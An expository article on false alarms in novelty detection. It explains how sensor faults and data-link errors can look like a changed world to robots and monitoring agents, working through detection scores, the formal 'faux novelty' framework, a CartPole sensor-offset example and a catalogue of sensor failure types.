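# False alarms in novelty detection: when sensor faults look like a changed world

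## What novelty detectors do and what stands between them and the world

A novelty detector scores how unlike past experience an input is and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Robots, industrial monitors and other automated agents use novelty detectors because their training covers only some of the conditions they will meet. The detector receives data about those conditions only through sensors and communication links, and when these fail, its input can be unlike anything before even though the world has not changed.

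For example, a fixed camera films an empty office corridor and sends a detector thousands of nearly identical frames. A transmission error then scrambles the lower half of one frame. The detector gives that frame a very high score, and the agent reports something new in the corridor, although nothing there has changed. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) mentions almost this case, a transmission glitch in a static scene, and uses the term "faux novelty" for novelty that exists only in the input or in the agent's verdict. An agent that acts on faux novelty may stop work, call for help or start to relearn a task it already performs well.

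### Scores and thresholds

Much of the research on novelty detectors is called out-of-distribution detection, where the "distribution" is the range of inputs that the training data represent. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the score.

One family measures distance to stored examples. The detector may look up the nearest familiar inputs, or it may summarise all of them by their average and spread. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, include the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the second route:

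z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new input, μ is the mean of the familiar inputs, and Σ is their covariance, a table of how much they vary individually and together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The formula divides by the usual variation, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the familiar data vary little. Daylight changes the corridor's overall brightness every day, so a somewhat brighter frame scores low, while a band of random pixels scores high.

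A detector can use less computation by relying on a classifier's confidence. The classifier assigns a probability to each class it knows, and the detector treats the input as possibly novel if the highest probability is low. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how classifiers tend to be overconfident about inputs very far from the training data, while distance scores struggle with new inputs close to a known class.

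Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. If f compresses and g rebuilds, the score is ‖x − g(f(x))‖², the squared difference between the input and its copy. A network trained only on familiar data should copy unfamiliar data badly, though Mittag and colleagues warn that a powerful autoencoder sometimes copies it well.

Detectors based on prediction error use a world model, which predicts the agent's next observation from its current state and action. They treat a large mismatch between the predicted and actual observations as novelty. This method can catch a change in how the world behaves even when each observation looks ordinary on its own. A related method trains several predictors on the same data and uses their disagreement as the novelty score.

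Every score still needs a threshold. Developers usually have no examples of the novelties to come, so they set it using familiar data. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) places the threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training set, and one detector in OOD-RL-Bench uses the highest score on familiar data held back from training. A threshold at the 99th percentile implies that the detector will flag about one ordinary input in a hundred, even with perfect sensors and an unchanged world.

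Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object that tuning a threshold requires some idea of what anomalies to expect. Their detector instead compares two quantities from the world model. The first is how far the current image shifts the model's estimate of the situation from the estimate based on history alone. The second is how much the same image improves the estimate of a model without history. In familiar conditions, a well-trained model keeps the first below the second, and the detector raises a flag when the first exceeds the second. This removes the need to choose a threshold, but the detector still uses the agent's past input as its reference. None of these scores includes a term for what caused a mismatch.

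### Why agents carry them, and the SAIL-ON programme

A policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, is not guaranteed to behave sensibly outside its training conditions. When a novelty detector raises a flag, the agent can do something other than follow its policy. Mittag and colleagues list deferring, intervening and reverting to a safe controller as possible responses. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes monitors that stop a robot mid-task so that a user can step in.

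Asking for help can be more efficient than stopping. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot learner requests human help when several versions of its policy disagree, which the method treats as a sign of novelty, or when it estimates a high risk of failure. In one study, ten people supervised simulated robots inserting pegs while also playing a memory-card game themselves. ThriftyDAgger improved both the robots' task completion and the people's game results over the next-best method for each. These gains depend on the requests being worth a person's attention.

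Other agents respond to the flag by updating their policy to suit what they take to be a changed world. In exploration, the novelty score serves as a reward, so the agent seeks out whatever scores high.

The largest organised test of such agents on unannounced changes was SAIL-ON, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), researchers had often invented the novelties their own systems then solved. DARPA therefore had some teams write software that generated novelties, others build the agents, and a government team evaluate them. The plan covered 42 months in three phases. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty?* (2020), work began in November 2019 and was to continue until 2023. The programme is now complete.

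*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a novelty-detection trial in which an agent played 100 games of Monopoly against three standard opponents. During one of those games, the evaluators introduced a novelty that stayed in force for the remaining games. The agent had to maintain its level of play and, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), emit a yes-or-no signal once it was confident that it had detected the novelty.

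Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, argues that an agent facing this kind of challenge would need a monitoring element that compares observations with expectations and a separate diagnostic element that proposes causes and chooses among them. In his example, an underwater vehicle veers to the right, and either a cross current or a misaligned propeller could be the cause. The novelty detector does only the monitoring, so whatever it flags still needs a diagnosis.

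SAIL-ON's definition of novelty did not settle whether a broken sensor counts. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, gives the definition as a "sudden, unannounced, and persistent change" in the entities of the environment. Zollicoffer and colleagues likewise reserve the word for permanent shifts and exclude one-off sensory errors. Requiring persistence rules out the single scrambled frame of the corridor, but not a sensor that fails permanently.

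The smart-home trials counted sensor faults as real novelties that a detector should flag. Agents had to recognise a resident's activities, such as cooking or sleeping, from motion, door, light and temperature sensors over 200 simulated days, with a novelty starting at a random point between days 30 and 50. One type of novelty brought visitors into the home. Another set every sensor in one room permanently to zero, and a third made motion sensors fire at random, to imitate the effect of a colder house on the hardware. OTACON, the detector that Holder and colleagues built, correctly flagged the visitors in 91% of trials but the zeroed sensors in only 17%. The researchers attribute the low figure to the small effect of the missing sensors on the agent's performance.

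### From the world to the reading

Boult and colleagues collect everything between the world and the agent's input into one function, the perceptual operator. It covers the sensor, its electronics, the data link and any preprocessing, and it can change over time because hardware does. The same corridor can then produce a new input. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, breaks the operator into parts for a single sensor:

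y = D(h(x) + b + n)

The sensor converts the measured quantity x into a value through the function h. The bias b is an offset in the sensor, and n is random noise that averages to zero. D is the data path, which covers whatever happens to the value between the sensor and the software. A healthy path leaves the value unchanged. For a sensor that measures its quantity directly, the reading is the data path applied to the sum of the measured quantity, the bias and the noise.

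A change in any term changes the reading. Suppose a gauge measures the water level in a tank, which is normally 120 centimetres. The figures below are invented.

| What changed | Quantity | Bias | Noise | Data path | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 0 | +0.2 | healthy | 120.2 |
| The water rose | 124 | 0 | +0.2 | healthy | 124.2 |
| The gauge's zero point moved | 120 | +4 | +0.2 | healthy | 124.2 |
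| The gauge became noisier | 120 | 0 | +4.2 | healthy | 124.2 |
| The link re-sent an old value | 120 | 0 | +0.2 | repeats 124.2 from an earlier day | 124.2 |

A detector that scores single readings against a norm of 120 cm gives every reading of 124.2 cm the same score, whether or not the water rose. A noisy gauge is a plausible explanation for such a reading only if its noise has increased. The noise in Klymenko's simulated tank has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, so an error of 4.2 cm almost never occurs. At five times that standard deviation, about one reading in eleven is off by at least 4.2 cm. A longer record would reveal this fault, because the readings would soon scatter on both sides of 120 cm.

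Each cause calls for a different response. The plant's operators deal with risen water, while a bad gauge needs maintenance and a bad link needs repair. Klymenko notes that confusing these causes can send a technician to a working sensor or make operators respond to a change that never happened. It can also lead them to dismiss a real event.

The same model fits the camera if we treat each pixel as a reading. Light from the corridor is the measured quantity, grain in the image is noise, and compression and the network are part of the data path. The scrambled frame results from a change in D alone.

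### Measuring a detector's errors

The detection rate is the share of true cases that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of all other inputs that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold, as a small example with 100 ordinary frames and 20 frames that show something new makes plain:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 0 | 70 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
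| New frames | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

With the threshold at 4, the detector flags 16 of the 20 new frames and 5 of the 100 ordinary ones, for a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. To catch 19 of the 20 new frames, or 95%, the detector needs a threshold below 2, and it then also flags 30 ordinary frames. That 30% is the FPR95, the false positive rate when the detector catches 95% of true cases.

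AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random new frame scores higher than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the new frame scores higher in 1,810 of the 2,000 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.905. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC but an FPR95 too high for practical use.

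Published figures for FPR95 need care, since much work on images reverses the definition. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so FPR95 means the share of new inputs that pass as familiar when 95% of familiar inputs pass. For the frames above, that happens at a threshold of 4, and FPR95 is 20% instead of 30%. The AUROC is the same under both definitions.

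False positive rates per input also make a detector that runs all day look better than it is. A 5% rate on a camera with 25 frames a second means more than one false flag every second. SAIL-ON therefore scored whole trials. Holder and colleagues count a trial as correct only if the agent raises a flag after the novelty begins and none before. OTACON raised premature alarms in at most 11% of trials for any type of novelty. A standard method that flags a rise in a classifier's errors did so in 76% to 100% of trials, even after tuning, because those errors varied so much on ordinary days. How far to trust any one flag also depends on how often real changes happen.

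All these measures depend on what counts as a true case. OOD-RL-Bench corrupts the observations in recorded runs and counts an alarm on them as correct, which is reasonable if the aim is to detect that something is wrong. For an agent that has to know whether the corridor has changed, the same alarm is a false positive. The sensitivity that helps a detector score high on such a benchmark can therefore also make it report a new corridor when a cable fails.

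## When the observation is new and the world is not

Whether an alarm about a failing cable is correct depends on what counts as novelty. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of their framework, defines novelty separately for the world, the agent's input and the agent's verdict. Under these definitions, an alarm can be correct as a report of novel input but false as a report of a novel world. In a 2024 book, Boult and colleagues apply the definitions to pole balancing, images, handwriting, text and Monopoly.

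### The parts of the framework

The framework describes the world at time t by a state wₜ, a list of numbers. The list can be limited to what matters for the task, such as the objects in a corridor and where they stand. The perceptual operator P turns this state into the agent's input, xₜ = P(wₜ), and the agent never has access to wₜ itself. The agent also has an internal state s. Its recognition function f takes the input and the previous internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action a:

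(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

Some internal states mean "this is new". They form the set N, which is empty for an agent without a novelty detector.

Novelty is also judged against the past, recorded in Eₜ, which contains every world state up to time t. Eₜ differs from the agent's memory because agents rarely store all their inputs and because it includes true states that no sensor delivers. Only an oracle, an imagined evaluator with full knowledge, can consult it. For a given task, Dʷ measures how much two world states differ, and Dᵒ measures how much the inputs they produce differ. Their respective thresholds are δʷ and δᵒ. A security firm that watches the corridor for intruders could choose a Dʷ that ignores the colour of the walls.

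With these parts, a state v at time t is

- a world novelty if min Dʷ(w, v) > δʷ, where the minimum runs over every w in Eₜ₋₁;
- an observation novelty if min Dᵒ(w, v) > δᵒ, over the same record;
- an agent novelty if the input P(v) puts the agent into a state in N.

The minimum selects the closest precedent, so a state counts as new only if it differs too much from even that one. Agent novelty depends only on whether the agent judges the state to be new, so there is none when the agent confidently mistakes a new object for a familiar one.

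Boult and colleagues note in their preprint that the old inputs may come from a different perceptual operator than today's. The comparison has to keep each input as its own operator produced it. If an evaluator passed the old corridor through today's scratched lens, the old and new frames would be equally scratched, and the observation novelty would disappear.

### Eight combinations and two kinds of false alarm

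Each kind of novelty can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The names in the table come from the framework. Those in quotation marks are finer distinctions from *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022), which applies the framework to software that recognises what people are doing in videos.

| World | Input | Agent | Name | In the corridor |
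|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | new | flag | Unanimous novelty | A ladder appears and the detector flags it |
| new | new | no flag | Ignored novelty | The ladder is in view but scores below the threshold |
| new | familiar | flag | Imperceptible novelty, "unverifiable" | Gas leaks unseen, and the detector happens to flag an ordinary frame |
| new | familiar | no flag | Imperceptible novelty | Gas leaks unseen, and the detector stays silent |
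| familiar | new | flag | Faux novelty, "faux observed" | A transmission error scrambles a frame and the detector flags it |
| familiar | new | no flag | Faux novelty, "ignored faux observation" | The scrambled frame scores below the threshold |
| familiar | familiar | flag | Faux novelty, "faux agent" | An ordinary frame scores above the threshold |
| familiar | familiar | no flag | No novelty | An ordinary frame scores low |

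Faux novelty fills three rows of the table and covers two kinds of false alarm. In the first, the sensing fails and the detector flags a scrambled frame that really is unlike everything in the record. In the second, the detector mistakenly flags an ordinary, familiar frame. In *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021) identify both sources of error for software that reads scanned pages, which are noise introduced when a device captures the page and the error rate of the model that reads it.

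Better detectors fix only one of these. A detector that reproduced Dᵒ and its threshold perfectly would never flag a familiar frame, but it would flag every scrambled frame whose difference exceeded the threshold. Thresholds are usually set at a percentile of familiar data, which determines how often the detector wrongly flags familiar frames but gives no information about how often a cable will fail.

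The agent cannot sort its flags into these categories by itself. It has no access to the world record, so it cannot establish whether the world is new. According to Boult and colleagues, it does not have the true Dᵒ either, and can only approximate it by learning from data or following fixed rules.

### When faux novelty does harm

The framework measures harm by regret, the extra loss that the agent's action causes compared with the best action available. If ℓ is the loss, a the action taken and b the best action, the regret for an input x is

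R = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, b)

Boult and colleagues define world regret, Rʷ, which measures the action against the true state of the world, and observation regret, Rᵒ, which measures it against what the input showed. They also define an agent regret, because a poor agent can do worse than the best agent would with the same input.

A novelty that causes almost no regret is "managed". A novelty for which world regret and observation regret disagree significantly is a "nuisance". For a sensor fault, the four possible outcomes are as follows:

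| | High observation regret | Low observation regret |
|---|---|---|
| High world regret | Faux | Faux nuisance |
| Low world regret | Faux nuisance | Managed faux |

Sensor faults easily produce high world regret with low observation regret. An agent that trusts a false reading may choose the best action for that reading, even though it is a poor action in the actual state of the world.

The definition does not specify how large a disagreement must be to count as significant. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) criticise the original model as imprecise and unable to deal with random variation in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*. They replace the condition with a statistical test for novelties that do not disturb the agent's task. The evaluator first measures regret over many normal runs. A new case is a nuisance if the agent's regret stays within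 two standard deviations of its normal mean while world regret moves more than two standard deviations from its own. Suppose a pole-balancing agent normally fails 20% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The upper limit is then 30%, so the agent counts as undisturbed if it fails 27% of the time but not if it fails 31% of the time.

Boult and colleagues give the example of an agent that balances a pole on a cart and receives only positions and speeds. If the cart changes colour, the agent balances the pole as well as before. But if the evaluators also penalise it for failing to report the colour change, world regret rises, and no agent with those sensors could have avoided the increase. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to leave such cases out or account for them in the scoring.

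Prijatelj and colleagues use "nuisance novelty" more loosely in their work on activity recognition, for anything new that is irrelevant to the task and that a good system should tolerate, such as the colour of a dancer's shirt or blur in the video. They tested two video classifiers on familiar clips altered in six ways not used in training, including blur, noise, rotation and inverted colours. Both classifiers lost accuracy, most clearly on rotated clips and inverted colours, although blur barely affected one of them. The activities in the clips had not changed, so the whole loss came from how the clips looked. A distorted input can make an agent less accurate at its task even when the agent doesn't flag the distortion.

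### A worked example: a pole and a crooked sensor

CartPole is a standard simulation in which a cart on a track carries a hinged pole. Every 0.02 seconds the agent pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The run fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. The world state includes gravity, the masses, the length of the pole and any sideways force on the cart. The agent receives only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

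Boult and colleagues' reference agent simulates both pushes one step ahead and picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. It weights the pole's angle at 1 and its angular velocity at 0.005, and it ignores the cart's position and velocity.

Suppose the angle sensor gains an offset of 5 degrees to the right while the physics stays the same. The framework's authors do not treat this case, but the standard equations of motion and their constants are enough to work it out. An upright pole now reads as leaning 5 degrees to the right. The agent pushes until the reading is near zero, and the pole then really leans 5 degrees to the left. A pole can hold a steady lean only if the cart accelerates underneath it, at a rate of

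9.8 × tan 5° ≈ 0.86 metres per second squared

The cart therefore accelerates to the left. Starting from rest at the centre, it reaches the end of its range after √(2 × 2.4 / 0.86) ≈ 2.4 seconds, or about 120 pushes. The run then fails, even though the pole never tilts close to 12 degrees.

The fast-moving cart is an unusual sight, but gravity, masses, lengths and forces have not changed. For CartPole, Boult and colleagues choose a dissimilarity measure, Dʷ, that compares how states evolve, so two states from the same physics have zero dissimilarity. There is therefore no world novelty, provided the sensor is not part of the world state.

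Whether the sensor fault counts as an observation novelty depends on the measure Dᵒ. A single reading of 5 degrees is not new to an agent that has watched many poles fall. Boult and colleagues use a more sensitive measure, which starts from the same reading and the same push with the healthy and the crooked sensor, then compares the next readings. A reading of zero means the pole is upright if the sensor is healthy, but already falling if the sensor is crooked. After one step, the angular velocities differ by about 1.6 degrees per second. With a low enough threshold, that difference is an observation novelty, and an agent that flags it has raised a false alarm about the physics.

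The flag is understandable because a steady sideways force of just under 1 newton on the cart would disturb the pole's angular velocity by the same amount. Such a force is a real change in the world, and Boult and colleagues simulated that too. It would also start to move the cart at once, so the cart's readings could help distinguish it from a sensor fault.

An agent that knew the true angle would keep the pole up, so the fault causes world regret. This regret shows only over a whole run. The published formula scores actions one step ahead, and by the last few steps no push can stop the cart, so even the best action scores as badly as the agent's. Observation regret depends on the agent used for comparison. The best agent that trusts its readings would push the same way, so observation regret is low and the fault is a faux nuisance. A cleverer agent might infer the offset from the runaway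 cart, and compared with that agent, observation regret is also high and the case is simply "faux". Boult and colleagues treat the two regrets as equal in CartPole because nothing hidden acts on the pole or cart, but this also requires accurate sensors.

The same kind of fault can be harmless in another sensor. If the position sensor reads half a metre too far to the right, this agent pushes exactly as before because it ignores position. The fault is a managed faux novelty unless the agent stops in response to the flag, which would itself cause the loss.

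Real changes can be equally harmless. In the simulations, reasonable changes to gravity or the length of the pole did not lower the near-optimal agent's performance, even though the agent kept planning with the old values. A sideways force did lower performance, and a force stronger than the agent's push made failure certain.

### Where the sensor ends and the world begins

The CartPole conclusion depends on treating the sensor as separate from the world state, and the two versions of the framework differ on this point. The preprint by Boult and colleagues keeps the changing perceptual operator outside the world state. The conference version stores the hardware settings as parameters in the world state wₜ, so a sensor offset changes the world state. The offset counts as a world novelty there only if Dʷ gives enough weight to hardware.

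A scratched lens produces new images of an unchanged corridor. The first scratched frame is a faux novelty if the world state excludes the lens. If the world state includes the lens and Dʷ counts it, the same frame is a world novelty, and the detector is correct to flag it.

Once the first frames showing the scratch enter the record, later ones have close precedents and are no longer observation novelties. A detector that compares every input with a fixed training set still flags them. By the definitions, its later alarms count as detector errors rather than sensing failures, although neither the lens nor the detector has changed since the scratch. Prijatelj and colleagues point out that if a system keeps only recent history, a forgotten state counts as novel again when it returns.

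Fog in front of an outdoor camera is part of the weather, so the first fog is a world novelty whether or not the camera counts as part of the world. Condensation on the lens can produce nearly the same picture, but it is a world novelty only if the camera counts as part of the world. Fog raises a separate question about what the world state should include, since the framework allows designers to limit it to what is relevant to the task. If a designer includes parked cars but leaves out the air between them and the camera, fog becomes indistinguishable from a dirty lens. That would be a poor choice for a self-driving car, since fog also affects what other drivers can see.

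If a camera is replaced with a model that renders colours more warmly, every frame may differ from the reference set even though the scene has not changed and the new camera works correctly. Faux novelty therefore includes more than sensor failure, and this kind of flag requires a new reference set rather than a repair.

Noise of a familiar kind should not count as novel, but the choice of Dᵒ can make it so. The grain in a night-time image falls differently in every frame. Under a strict pixel comparison with a tight threshold, each grainy frame may count as new, while a comparison of the amount of grain would match it to many earlier frames. Prijatelj and colleagues describe pixel comparison as very literal because it registers any change, and suggest comparing a neural network's encodings instead. If the noise is familiar under Dᵒ and the detector still flags it, the error is the detector's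 own.

The hardest case is a sensor that is plainly an object in the world. Prijatelj and colleagues describe a camera that gets knocked over, which rotates its picture. They treat this as an event in the world, though they say that an activity-recognition system should tolerate it if the activities are known. But they call colour shifts caused by sensor error "faux novelty". Both the fall and the colour shifts change the perceptual operator without affecting the people in view. The only difference seems to be that a bystander could see the camera fall.

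The table gives the verdicts on the assumption that, where the sensor is inside the world state, Dʷ counts changes to it.

| Case | Sensor outside the world state | Sensor inside the world state |
|---|---|---|
| First frame through a scratched lens | Faux novelty | World novelty |
| First fog in front of the camera | World novelty | World novelty |
| Replaced camera with new colours | Faux novelty | World novelty |
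| Camera knocked over | Faux novelty | World novelty |
| 5-degree offset in CartPole | Faux novelty | World novelty |
| Familiar noise, flagged | Detector error | Detector error |
| Ordinary frame, flagged | Detector error | Detector error |

For most agents, leaving the sensor out of the world state is the more useful convention. If the world state includes all the hardware and Dʷ counts every change to it, no sensor fault can produce a false alarm, because every fault is by definition a change in the world. The agent still has to choose between calling for a repair and relearning its task, and this definition doesn't help it decide. An agent whose job is to maintain the cameras is an exception, because a scratched lens is a change it should report.

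### Other definitions

The handwriting paper by Prijatelj and colleagues treats changes in image capture differently depending on the task. It defines the world as pages of handwritten documents and treats noise during capture as faux novelty. But for the task of recognising a document's overall appearance, it lists "perceptual sensor changes" among world novelties. The dataset's labels determine what counts as new, and they separate standard scans from blurred ones. This makes sense if the task is to sort images, but a new scanner does not change the page. The paper gives no rule for a scanner that becomes noisy and stays noisy.

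Zollicoffer and colleagues count a change as a novelty only if it is permanent, whether it affects what the agent observes or how the world behaves. A lasting 5-degree offset is therefore a genuine novelty. Their examples include noise added to a simulation of a walking humanoid and cars that become invisible in an Atari game. This definition is reasonable for deciding whether to halt an agent, since its policy may be unreliable whether the observations or the world changed, but it doesn't help decide what to do after the halt. It also means that nobody can classify a fault when it first appears, because a glitch and the start of a permanent failure can look identical.

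According to *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a test environment for physical reasoning, DARPA's SAIL-ON programme defined novelty as situations that violate assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. Strictly, this definition excludes a crooked sensor, because the false assumption is about the sensor, not the pole. In practice, an agent cannot tell from a failed prediction which assumption was false.

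*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues) instead defines an aspect of the environment as novel for an agent if the agent cannot derive it from its knowledge. Novelty can also depend on the agent's sensors. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) give an example in *NovelGym*, a test environment built on grid worlds. A mirrored floor plan is new to an agent that navigates by a fixed layout, but it may not be new to one that steers by laser distance readings.

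Like the knowledge-based definition, those of Boult and colleagues refer to a particular agent's history and task, but the knowledge-based definition has no oracle that can declare the world unchanged. The agent built by Goel and colleagues treats a failed prediction as a sign that its knowledge of the world is incomplete, so a false reading would look like a gap in its knowledge. Goel and colleagues also use "nuisance" in their own sense, for a novelty that neither blocks the agent's plan nor makes a shorter one possible. Under that definition, a harmless sensor offset and a harmless new object can both be nuisances, whether or not two measures of regret disagree.

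*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) generalises the framework by replacing its three fixed spaces with one reusable template. Each space consists of a set of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity and a record of past observations. Something is novel in a space if it is not already known there. Designers can combine as many spaces as they need and specify how each affects the others.

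This offers a way around the dispute over whether a sensor is part of the world. A designer could give the sensor its own space, between the world and the input, with its own record of past conditions. The 5-degree offset would then be new in the sensor space and absent from the world space. Prijatelj and colleagues do not develop this case. They concentrate on the simplest arrangement, in which a learner observes the world through a perfect channel and sensor faults cannot occur. Even with separate spaces, the agent would still have to find out which one had changed. The paper calls hypotheses "observationally equivalent" if the available observations can neither confirm nor rule out any of them, as when a single reading of 5 degrees could come from a leaning pole or a crooked sensor.

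## How sensors and data links fail, and which failures look like novelty

The crooked angle sensor in CartPole has a constant offset, which is one of about ten common ways a sensor or its data link can fail. Some of these failures set off a novelty detector because they produce readings unlike any before. Others produce ordinary readings, so the detector raises no alarm even if the world changes.

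Recordings of real sensor faults are rare, as Balaban, Saxena and colleagues note in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*. Engineers therefore use formulas to simulate faults and insert the simulated faults into recordings from working sensors. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), which describes a system that locates broken sensors in smart homes, gives formulas for spikes, stuck values, noise and drift. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds offsets, clamped values, gaps and timing errors.

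In the table, r(t) is the reading that a healthy sensor and link would deliver at time t, y(t) is what the software receives, and t₀ is the moment the fault begins.

| Fault | Formula | Typical cause | Effect on a novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | y(t₀) = r(t₀) + A | Wrongly decoded value | Raises a brief flag |
| Bias step | y(t) = r(t) + b | Knock or poor repair | Raises a flag or hides a change |
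| Drift | y(t) = r(t) + d·(t − t₀) | Ageing | Silent at first, then like a bias |
| Noise growth | y(t) = r(t) + e(t), with e random | Failing electronics | Raises scattered flags, hides small changes |
| Stuck value | y(t) = s | Jammed part, frozen software | Hides changes if s is a normal value |
| Saturation | y(t) = min(max(r(t), L), U) | Quantity beyond the sensor's range | Flags a real change, hides its size |
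| Dropout | y(t) = nothing, or a filler | Broken cable, lost packets | Depends on the filler |
| Replayed segment | y(t) = r(t − k) | Buffer that re-sends old data | Hides changes |
| Wrong timestamp | y(t + τ) = r(t) | Clock error, delay | Raises flags when things move |
| Flipped bit | y(t₀) = r(t₀) ± 2ᵏ units | Electrical interference | Raises a flag if the bit is a high one |

The formulas for a replay and a wrong timestamp both shift data in time, but a replay repeats data the software already has, while a wrong timestamp puts a false time on new data.

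### Faults that push readings out of the familiar range

Klymenko's water tank has a normal level of 120 cm and noise of 0.5 cm. A detector that flags any reading more than 1.5 cm from 120 cm would flag about one reading in 370 when the gauge works properly and the level hasn't changed.

A spike is easy to flag and lasts for only one reading. Windmann and colleagues describe one cause, in which a system encodes an out-of-range reading in binary and then decodes it as an extreme value. Software can remove such outliers from stored data, but live systems often lack this step. A filter that removes them may also remove a real event that lasts for only one reading.

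A flipped bit can look like a spike, but the size of the error depends on which bit flips. If the gauge stores 120.2 cm as 1,202 tenths of a centimetre in a 12-bit number, flipping the lowest bit gives 120.3 cm, a change too small to distinguish from noise. Flipping the highest gives 325.0 cm. The detector catches a flip only in the seven highest bits. If the link checks for transmission errors and discards damaged values, the result is a dropout instead.

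A bias step shifts every later reading by the same amount. Windmann and colleagues cite aerospace work that lists biases of 1.2% to 60% of a sensor's nominal value. For a gauge at 120 cm, a 1.2% bias is 1.44 cm, which is enough for ordinary noise to push nearly half of the readings past the detector's limit. A bias can also hide a real change. If the gauge reads 4 cm too low and the water rises by 4 cm, the readings return to 120 cm.

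Drift can also push readings past the detector's limit, but it does so slowly. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) defines drift as a change over time in a sensor's gain and offset, the factor and the constant that turn its signal into a reading. It cites a data sheet that gives a maximum gain drift of 5% a year for electrochemical sensors. At that rate, a gauge reading of 120 cm would shift by 6 cm in a year. The daily change is about a thirtieth of the noise, yet after three months half of the readings would be past the limit. A detector that keeps updating its reference from recent readings might never flag the drift, but it would also miss a real trend of the same speed.

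As a sensor gets noisier, its readings scatter more widely on both sides of the true value. Windmann and colleagues cite experiments that added noise of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the local standard deviation to real recordings. In the tank, noise at 1.5 times would raise the share of flagged readings from 0.3% to about 10%, and noise at 3 times would raise it to about 34%.

Whether a fault looks new also depends on what the detector measures. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) simulates three years of monitoring a steel beam under changing temperature and load, with both damage and sensor faults. One fault multiplies the vibration signal by a constant factor between 1.1 and 3.1. A detector that measures vibration strength would respond to this, but one that measures the beam's natural frequency would not, because scaling the signal doesn't change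 its frequency. The benchmark represents a detached cable as a wave that quickly dies away, which could be mistaken for a beam ringing after a blow.

### Faults that produce ordinary readings

The detector will not flag a water gauge stuck at 120.2 cm, even if the water rises to 150 cm, because the stuck readings stay closer to the norm than healthy ones do. A check for missing variation would catch this gauge, but some healthy sensors also stay constant for hours. For example, a working motion sensor in an empty room reads zero, just like one that is stuck at zero. Borhani and colleagues point out that many faults break the usual relations between sensors without causing a large deviation in any one of them.

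A replayed segment is harder to detect because it contains normal noise and movement. If a link replays ten minutes of an empty corridor, every frame exactly matches an earlier one, so none is an observation novelty when judged on its own. An intruder could walk through unseen. The replay may be detectable at its start and end, for instance if night-time frames suddenly appear at noon.

Weak sensitivity, or attenuation, also makes changes look smaller than they are. In simulations by Windmann and colleagues, it shrinks each deviation from a sensor's average to as little as a quarter of its true size. A 4 cm rise in the tank level would then appear as 1 cm, which is within the detector's limit.

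Saturation differs from most other faults because the measured quantity causes it. *Efficient Sensor Fault Detection Using Group Testing* (2015), which uses vibration data from a Californian bridge, considers spikes, drift, noise and a distortion that usually appears outside the sensor's working range. Of these, only the distortion depends on the measured signal. A water gauge with an upper limit of 130 cm reads about 130 cm whether the water stands at 131 or 150 cm. A novelty flag would be correct in either case, but the agent cannot tell how far the water has risen.

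How a dropout looks to the detector depends on what the software puts in the gap. If a broken cable is recorded as a zero, the reading is 240 standard deviations below the tank's normal level, and the high novelty score can cause a false alarm. If the software repeats the last valid reading, the dropout looks like a stuck sensor, and the detector can miss a real event. An explicit "missing" marker avoids both problems if the detector can handle it.

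A wrong timestamp leaves every value intact but assigns it to the wrong time. The resulting error is roughly the rate of change multiplied by the timing error. If a clock is 30 seconds off and the water is rising by 2 cm a minute, each reading is 1 cm away from the true level at its stated time. If the water is still, the wrong time causes no error in the level. A detector can detect this fault if it predicts the value for a given moment, but not if it scores values alone.

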